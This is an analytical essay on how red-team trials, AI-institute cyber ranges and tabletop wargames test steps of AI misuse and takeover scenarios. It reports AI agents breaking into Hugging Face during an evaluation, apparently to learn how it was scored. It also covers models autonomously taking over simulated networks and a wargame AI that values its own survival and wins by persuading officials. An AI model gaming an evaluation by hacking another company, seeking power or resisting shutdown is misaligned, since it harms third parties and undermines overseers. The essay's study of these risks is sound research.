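An incident in July 2026 partly tested the escape step. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that its main purpose seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored.

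AI agents have now worked together to break into another company's computers without permission, a step that some readers might have doubted. But Lifland had a different doubt, about whether escaping would help an AI gain power. As far as METR could tell, these agents weren't trying to gain power, and people found out what they had done within weeks. The quick discovery fits his view that an AI that leaves its company is likely to attract attention, although these agents were pursuing a score and had less reason to hide than an AI planning a takeover would. The incident also doesn't show how long copies of a model could survive on outside computers if they tried to stay hidden while defenders looked for them.

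## Misuse chains tested by red teams, trials and cyber ranges

The Hugging Face break-in tested a step of the takeover stories by accident. Researchers can test many steps of a misuse story deliberately, because people and AI systems can attempt them under supervision without hurting anyone. In a *red-team exercise*, they play the attacker to see which steps they can complete. If the organisers also randomly choose which participants get an AI's help, they can measure how much difference that help makes.

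### Planning a biological attack

In 2023 people argued a lot about whether a chatbot could help terrorists plan a biological attack, but there was very little evidence. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a test of this at RAND with 15 groups of three researchers. Each group played a malicious organisation, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, and had seven weeks to write an attack plan. Some groups could use only the internet, and the others also had one of two chatbots from summer 2023.

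Four biologists and four security experts scored the plans from 1 to 9. RAND multiplied each plan's biology and operations scores and took the square root, because an attack fails if either half of the plan fails. A plan with a 9 and a 1 would therefore get 3, rather than the average of 5. One group with a chatbot scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, giving it a combined score of 2.37.

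The main comparison covered 12 groups. Those with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and those without averaged 3.52, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the plans was good enough for someone to carry out an effective attack.

A group's members seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. RAND added three groups with different skills, all with access to a chatbot. Two knew little about biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last. The other group was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards and wrote the best of the 15 plans, but RAND attributed the plan's high biology score to careful reading of academic papers. The plan also skipped a review stage that had lowered the other groups' scores.

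Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned readers not to treat the result as conclusive. Only four groups in the main comparison worked without a chatbot, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. One of the chatbots also refused to answer many detailed questions, so the exercise provides little evidence of what that model could have done without its safeguards. Mouton and colleagues point out that they tested only planning, and that carrying out a plan would probably be harder.

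### Laboratory work by beginners

The laboratory part of such an attack takes skills that people usually learn from a mentor. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could take the mentor's place. In summer 2025, they gave 153 beginners, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a real laboratory. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

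The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that isn't known to cause disease, and staff told participants what to achieve but not how. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

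Too few people finished to show whether AI made a difference. The results fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36 per cent of the time.

The intermediate stages are more informative. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 of them, and the AI group had a higher success rate at 21. People with AI also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For estimating risk, the top of that range may be the most useful number in the study, because it makes a tenfold boost from those models very unlikely.

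The trial also tested whether experts can tell in advance which steps are hard. Specialists and superforecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both figures were much too high. The team had expected growing cells to be difficult, because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, but 55 per cent of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than the team had expected from pilot tests and talks with experts. A critic looking for the implausible steps in a story about this work could easily have picked growing cells and missed the steps that stopped nearly everyone.

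Written tests would have been misleading too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models outperformed PhD-level experts at writing laboratory procedures and at troubleshooting. But a beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

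### The steps that neither study covered

The table sets the two studies against a simple version of the whole chain.

| Step | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| A group decides to attack with a biological weapon | Neither study |
| It writes a workable plan | RAND, with chatbots from 2023 |
| It gets materials and a place to work | Neither study, since Hong and colleagues provided both |
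| It does the laboratory work | Hong and colleagues, with models from 2025 and as separate tasks |
| It uses the result to kill many people without getting caught first | RAND scored plans for this, but nobody tested it |

No one can multiply these results together to get the chance of an attack. RAND measured how good a plan looked to experts, which isn't a probability. Hong and colleagues measured a success rate, but only for people who already had a laboratory. They also simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. The studies used models about two years apart, so they don't describe what any single AI could do from start to finish.

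Suppose a new model raised beginners' success in a laboratory trial from 5 to 50 per cent. That would be alarming, and it would make a successful attack by a beginner ten times as likely if nothing else changed. But the actual probability would still depend on how many groups want to attack, how many could get the materials, and how many would be caught. A group that could recruit a trained biologist might gain much less from the model than the trial suggested.

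Mouton and colleagues found 36 attacks with biological weapons among 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, and the typical death toll was zero. They took this as a sign that such attacks are hard to carry out. The record could also mean that few terrorists want to try, in which case a safeguard that makes the laboratory work harder would prevent fewer attacks than its designers hope.

### Estimating AI's effect on each step of a cyberattack

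Cyberattacks happen constantly, so analysts have far more data on them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the six-step method described earlier to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. For each kind, they calculate the expected yearly damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

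In a hypothetical example, 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, succeed 2 per cent of the time and cause $50,000 of damage per success, for a total of $1 million a year. If AI doubled both their attempts and their chance of success, the total would be $4 million. Researchers who tested only whether AI helps an attack succeed would estimate $2 million, because they would miss the increase in attempts.

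To estimate an attack's chance of success, the team splits the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. The team keeps only the categories where failure could ruin the whole attack. For most of these, it estimates the chance of success without AI, mainly from past incidents, and then multiplies the estimates together.

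An attacker may have to carry out the same category of step several times in one attack, and the second time is often easier because the first method still works. The team therefore asks experts for one probability that covers all the steps in that category. This keeps the questions manageable but doesn't show which attempt is the difficult one.

Nine cybersecurity experts then judged how AI would change these numbers for one kind of attack, given its scores on test problems. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. To cover more attacks, the team also tried using language models as experts. The models' probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but the models often predicted smaller increases in the quantities.

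The estimates suggested that the AI of the time was already increasing the damage from seven of the nine kinds of attack. AI contributed through all four parts of the formula, and none of them was the main cause in every case, which is a problem for anyone looking for one decisive step. However, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions yet. The two sets of test problems they used contain only technical tasks, so their estimate of how much AI helps attackers trick people, for example, is extrapolated from how well it writes and breaks software.

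### Simulated networks that AI learned to break into

The same team considered modelling one typical network in detail but decided against it, because no single network can represent the rest. AISI has taken the detailed approach, but it measures success instead of estimating it. It builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that an AI model tries to take over without human help.

No model had completed either of AISI's two cyber ranges before the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The first range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview failed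 to complete the second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment.

Cooling Tower remained unsolved for only about another month. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed it in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones three times. AISI described both ranges as small and undefended, and the models started with access to the network, so these results may not carry over to a well-protected company.

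AISI spent five months building a range called Zero Energy to test that. It designed the range with a security firm, followed many of the practices that experts recommend, and left no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over the network in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

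| Tested | Range | Protection | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Weak | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Weak | None |
| By May 2026 | The Last Ones | Weak | Newer Mythos Preview, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
| By May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Weak | Newer Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| Reported December 2026 | Zero Energy | Strong, but nobody responding | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

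GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing. The price matters as well as the success rate because attackers can repeat a cheap attack against many targets, which raises the number of attempts in Murray and colleagues' formula.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. The network had automatic protection on each computer, but no staff or AI to find and remove intruders. AISI had switched off one set of Windows defences for technical reasons and hadn't installed the latest security updates. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' systems. A configuration mistake let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, as the designers had intended them to do.

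AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. The protection from safeguards may not last, because people can remove them from models they download. In AISI's 2025 tests, downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best ones, and AISI later measured smaller gaps. Those later measurements don't show whether downloadable models will also catch up with the jump that began with Mythos Preview.

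At the start of 2026, a threat narrative in which an AI breaks into a well-protected company would probably have stopped being plausible at that step. The natural objection now is that a security team would notice the intrusion and stop it. Zero Energy can't settle that objection, but a range with active defenders could, and AISI has said it plans to build ranges with monitoring and real-time response.

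### How long a stall lasts

RAND showed how quickly a result can become outdated by repeating one of its own tests. In the earlier study, people had eight hours to solve hacking challenges with the help of chatbots from August 2025, and even those with technical training almost never solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to newer models that could run commands themselves. The models solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the people supervising them needed no special knowledge.

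The models had improved between the two studies, but the researchers had also changed how they used them. In the first study, a person had to understand the chatbot's advice and act on it, while in the second the AI did the work and a person only restarted it when it got stuck. The first study's finding about people using chatbots was correct, but anyone who took it as a measure of what AI could do would have been badly wrong within a year.

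A model that gets slightly more reliable at every step can turn a long attack chain that nearly always fails into one that usually works. If the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally hard, a model that completed each step 90 per cent of the time would finish the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time. At 96 per cent per step it would finish 27 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent, 72 per cent of the time. The real steps aren't equally hard, but the same effect applies.

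In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks these skills increasingly come from general improvements in programming and in working without help. A point where models stall can therefore disappear even if no developer tries to remove it.

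Writers should date each stall and name the model version the evidence concerns. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that people disagreed about Mythos Preview partly because they were discussing two versions. The early one was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, and the later one was much stronger. It also helps to record whether the safeguards were on, how much computing the model could use, and whether the model advised a person or acted by itself.

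The biology results also need updating. The beginners in Hong and colleagues' trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025, and the researchers warn against treating their figures as a worst case for newer models. But the laboratory obstacles may not have disappeared as fast as the hacking ones did. An AI can carry out every step of a cyberattack on a computer, retry within seconds and see at once whether it worked, whereas cells take days to grow and someone has to handle them. Repeating the trial with current models, ideally with enough people to detect a doubling, could show how much this difference matters.

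Evidence that a step is possible can also go out of date, because defenders improve. Zero Energy used security updates from before September 2026, and the flaws that the models exploited may not exist in a newer system. But the models found their own way in, so they might do so again. AISI could check by updating the same network every few months and rerunning the test.

### Company thresholds and the objection to them

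AI companies use tests like these to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Meta's threat scenarios are one example. A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, if it can work without human help to either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

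The first condition covers a single step, and the second covers a chain of steps that ends when the attack succeeds. Neither covers how many people would misuse the model, what they would attack or how much harm they would do. Murray and colleagues object that a company relying on such thresholds never measures risk. It may add a safeguard when a model crosses a threshold, but it can't say how much the safeguard reduces risk or whether that is enough. Testing abilities one at a time can also miss how they combine.

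The objection works in both directions. A model might cross the threshold without adding much risk, if its safeguards hold and the few people who could get around them already have the necessary skills. A model well below the threshold might do great damage by helping thousands of mediocre criminals send better phishing messages. In the made-up example with 100 groups, raising the number of groups to 1,000 would multiply the damage by ten, even if no attack became more advanced.

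Different tests of the same ability can also disagree. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the hardest group. The same model took over Zero Energy in all 11 of its completed runs. AISI considers its own results consistent with a "Critical" rating, and they fit the second condition fairly well. Irregular's results make it more debatable whether the model meets the first condition, since it isn't clear how many systems count as "many".

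Irregular designed *CyScenarioBench* around another gap between tests and attacks. Models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order or recover from their own mistakes. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short tasks at least once, but its average success rate on the longer scenarios was 59 per cent. The first figure counts any success and the second is an average, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a company that looked only at the short tasks would probably overestimate how often the model could complete an attack.

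Companies can reasonably defend relying on ability tests, because they can run them in days or weeks, before releasing a model, whereas nobody can yet calculate risk well enough to act on the number. OpenAI began strengthening its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra when early tests didn't rule out the "Critical" level. Murray and colleagues' method also depends on ability tests, and once a model solves every problem in a test, the method can't measure further progress until someone writes a harder one.

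A company could keep its thresholds as a warning and use a model of the whole attack to decide what to test next. For hacking, it would now run fewer tests of whether an AI can break into an unmonitored network and more of whether the AI can stay hidden from defenders looking for it. The company would also need to find out how many attackers have started using AI, which no test of the AI can measure.

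## Tabletop exercises in which players supply the objections

Tests can show an AI model's abilities, but not how a president or chief executive would respond to the model. In a *tabletop exercise*, people act out those responses. Each participant acts for a government, a company or an AI system, and their choices, rather than one writer's plan, determine the story.

### How a game produces a chain

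The organiser describes a starting situation, hands out roles and gives each player goals, some of them secret. In each turn, which may cover a week or several months of the story, the players negotiate and tell a referee what they want to do. The referee decides which actions work and describes the new situation. In a debrief afterwards, everyone discusses what happened and why.

Suppose a group plays the race example. The player acting as chief executive knows about the worrying test results and has instructions to protect the company's lead. In the second turn, the player acting as president hears a rumour about the results and orders the company to hand them over, which didn't happen in the written version. The referee has to decide whether the company can refuse. If nobody knows, the organiser should write down a question about who has legal authority over an AI company in an emergency.

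A single author could easily miss this, because the author plays every part and the story ends early unless the president stays quiet. Someone playing the president in an exercise doesn't care how the story was supposed to end. The AI Futures Project values its own exercise partly because players who follow the incentives of their roles tend to produce a story that is roughly in equilibrium. It compares AI policy to planning an invasion, where a general should consider how the enemy might react.

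Players are most useful for finding steps where someone would not act as the story requires, or where the writer has forgotten a defence. They are less useful for testing technical steps. If the AI's player announces that the model has copied itself to outside servers, the other players can object, but the referee decides whether it worked, and has only opinion to go on. Technical red-team trials give much better evidence about whether a model could do this.

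### What opposing players did

*Intelligence Rising* is one of the longest-running games of this kind. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and gained firmer rules in 2019. Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) developed it with Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University and others. CSER says the game is meant to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. Usually four teams, representing governments such as the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet and Baidu, try to build radically transformative AI.

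In 2024 the three lead facilitators published lessons from nearly four years of games. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), they found that technology companies generally ended up in a race, emphasising safety to governments but often giving it low priority internally. Governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

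The companies' behaviour makes one step of the race example easier to believe, because it suggests that leaders under pressure do carry on. The military attacks make the rival's restraint harder to believe. In the written version, the rival stays two months behind and does nothing else, whereas a player in that position might bomb the leader's data centres. The writer would have to explain why the rival's government holds back, or accept that the story may end in a war before any AI takes over. We don't know how far behind a government would have to feel before it attacked. Researchers can discover that question through a game but can't answer it that way, since players lose nothing by starting a war.

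These findings are also somewhat circular, because they come from the three facilitators who ran the games. A facilitator who expects a race may find racing moves more believable. An independent party questioned the facilitators, which is better than having them write down whatever they remembered, but outside observers who counted how often each pattern occurred would provide stronger evidence.

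The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, and has since built an exercise around that scenario. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a game with a dozen players, including a president, a chief of staff and a man who represented the entire AI safety community. Each half-hour round represented a few months, and AI improved at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. His AI wasn't evil, but it would choose its own survival over what was right for humanity.

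Two other games run on this model had opposite endings. In one, a competent American government feared a takeover and led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. The AIs won easily in the other, where China had the competent and worried government. China had nothing to offer the American side, which was ahead and not worried about a takeover, and it had only about nine months before superintelligence arrived. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more aggressively, so it is unclear how much of the loss was due to China's position and how much to the player's decisions.

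A participant in both games came away thinking that AIs could in effect take over by persuasion while they were very good at it but not yet superhuman. Beyond a certain point everyone important needed an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited any conflict between people. Working backward had already suggested a similar way past the last step of the race example, by having officials rely on the model for information. But the participant wasn't sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the game. The players had got past the stall partly by assuming a capability nobody has demonstrated.

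The game with the worried China also exposed a more specific gap in safety testing. The AI sought power but observed some ethical limits, and the American companies' tests missed its power-seeking because they mostly checked for blatant misbehaviour. The participant knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, thought realistic test environments were hard to build, and had no solution to suggest. A research team could start work on such tests without accepting the rest of the story.

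The objections raised in the 25 or so earlier exercises are harder to trace. They helped to shape *AI 2027*, but the finished scenario doesn't show which steps players had doubted.

### What players on the same side wanted to know

In RAND's exercises, 10 to 16 people act as senior officials advising the American president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Nobody plays an opponent, such as China or the AI. The players react to a crisis that RAND has written, so they mostly learn what they would need to know and what they would be unable to do. Rich Girven, introducing the series, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 hours of players' time.

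Smith and colleagues ran one scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times with different players over two months from spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

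In the first turn, the players' plans depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both, so a mistake about the attacker could ruin the response. The table lists some of the questions they raised.

| Question | Groups that raised it |
|---|---|
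| Who carried out the attack, and was China involved? | 4 of 4 |
| Will there be more attacks? | 4 of 4 |
| Can the government shut down the dangerous machines without shutting down all of them? | 4 of 4 |
| How can anyone fight back against a rogue AI? | 4 of 4 |
| How will the public react? | 2 of 4 |
| Can officials still trust their communications? | 1 of 4 |

Four groups read the same situation separately and agreed well on the main questions, though this is only a rough test of agreement. Some of the agreement came from the briefing, which described a government struggling to identify the attacker and had players decide what to do about it. The last row is more informative about coverage. Every group's plan for the second turn required close coordination with companies and foreign governments, but only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the networks needed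 for this. If a quarter of all groups would notice this problem, the chance of catching it would be 25 per cent with a single run and about 82 per cent with six.

The two groups that discussed the public disagreed about what to ask civilians to do. Some players wanted them to destroy machines that might be infected, but others thought this would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Specialists in civil defence may already know a good deal about how people behave in such emergencies, so the organisers should ask them before treating this as an unknown.

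Smith and colleagues planned to rerun the scenario with changed assumptions. For example, they might let players identify the attacker quickly or give the country better-protected infrastructure. This is a good way to rank the unknowns. If players who know at once that an AI is responsible still can't agree on a response, faster identification would help less than it seemed.

One of the questions probably also led to later research. Players had suggested fighting the AI in ways that ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. A month after the results came out, Vermeer, who had worked on the exercise, published his paper on extreme responses to a rogue AI, including electromagnetic pulses. He told Vox that when such scenarios come up, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". He may have heard the same ideas elsewhere, but his paper examines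 the kind of proposal that players made when they had no better ideas.

A second scenario, Two Moonshots, is closer to the race example. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already done so and asks for government support. The players wanted to know whether these claims were true, how much time they had, and whether reaching AGI first would give a country a lasting advantage. Those most afraid of falling behind wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those more worried about safety would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

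The third step of the race example, in which the leaders carry on because a rival is close, therefore depends on a belief about how long a lead would last. Historians could check how long countries kept their lead in earlier technologies, although a technology that improves itself might not follow the same pattern. Girven expected RAND to eventually combine the results from all its scenarios, which could show whether players ask the same questions even in very different crises.

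The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a related exercise in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry spent the day discussing scenarios that the organisers had prepared, according to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*. The exercise was closer to the two-axis method with a third axis than to a game. The organisers selected five of the 30 possible combinations of five rates of AI progress, two levels of controllability and three numbers of leading developers.

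Cass-Beggs and da Mota left out scenarios where AI in 2030 is about as capable as people, reasoning that superintelligence would follow almost immediately. Critics of *AI 2027* doubt that it would. Players in a game would have had to play through that step, and could have objected that superintelligence hadn't arrived yet. Workshop participants could explore what superintelligence might do to national security, but had no turn in which to raise that objection.

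It did record other unknowns, including whether two countries that each controlled a superintelligence would reach a stable standoff or stumble into war, and whether anyone could control a superintelligence at all. Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought control highly unlikely, at least if superintelligence arrived soon, but included controllable versions because some companies and policymakers are counting on them.

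Most of the resulting recommendations are policies. One is to consider agreed procedures for sabotage and retaliation between AI powers, which might limit the kind of attack that players launched in *Intelligence Rising*. The closest to a research question is a request for scientists to define the capabilities beyond which a system could become an uncontrollable superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published their findings as preliminary in 2026 and hoped others would do more detailed work.

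### Referees, players and time

A referee can unintentionally hide the point where a story stalls. When the AI's player says the model has won over the president, the referee has to rule within a minute or two or the game stops. The ruling may be a guess, but the other players treat it as fact and build on it. Some players of the AI Futures Project's exercise have complained about how much depended on the referee's hurried decisions. An organiser looking for research questions should have someone write down every ruling the referee couldn't support with evidence, because those are the steps nobody in the room could explain.

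A similar problem is that a human has to play the AI. Adler, who played it, admitted that his plans were probably all worse than what a real superintelligence would come up with. A human player's failure to take over is therefore weak evidence that takeover is hard. A success would be more worrying, unless it depended on a generous referee.

Other people can run the same exercise with their own referees. The organisers of the *AGI × Animals Wargame* played the AI Futures Project's version once without changes to learn how it worked, then wrote a new scenario about animal welfare, with roles for meat companies and campaigners. New roles improve coverage by bringing new objections, but a group that copies a game may also copy its assumptions about how fast AI improves. Organisers could test the referees more directly by describing the same move to several of them separately and comparing their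 rulings.

The choice of players also affects which objections come up. Of the 50 players in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Many of the officials worked on AI policy, had shown an interest in it or had been recommended by somebody already invited. A real emergency committee might include several people who had never thought about a rogue AI and who would refuse to believe in one for much longer than these players. RAND did recruit some officials without technical backgrounds for this reason, and one of its four groups consisted entirely of people currently or formerly in government. Comparing that group's questions with those of a mostly analyst group would show how much the choice of players matters.

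Short sessions suit stories in which the catastrophe happens quickly. RAND's players have two hours, and its crises take place 12 to 18 months from now in a world that has otherwise barely changed. The slow failure that Christiano described would give them no single event to respond to. An organiser could have each turn represent five years, but the players would then be guessing about institutions that don't exist yet, and they would have less basis for objecting that an official would never act as described.

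Each game also follows only one path. The dice and the players' choices, as well as which government was worried, could have caused the opposite endings in the two AI Futures games. RAND's 52 runs average about six per scenario, enough to find recurring questions but too few to estimate how often a crisis would end badly. To learn what effect one assumption has, an organiser would have to keep the starting situation and the AI's values fixed, change only that assumption, and play both versions several times with new players.
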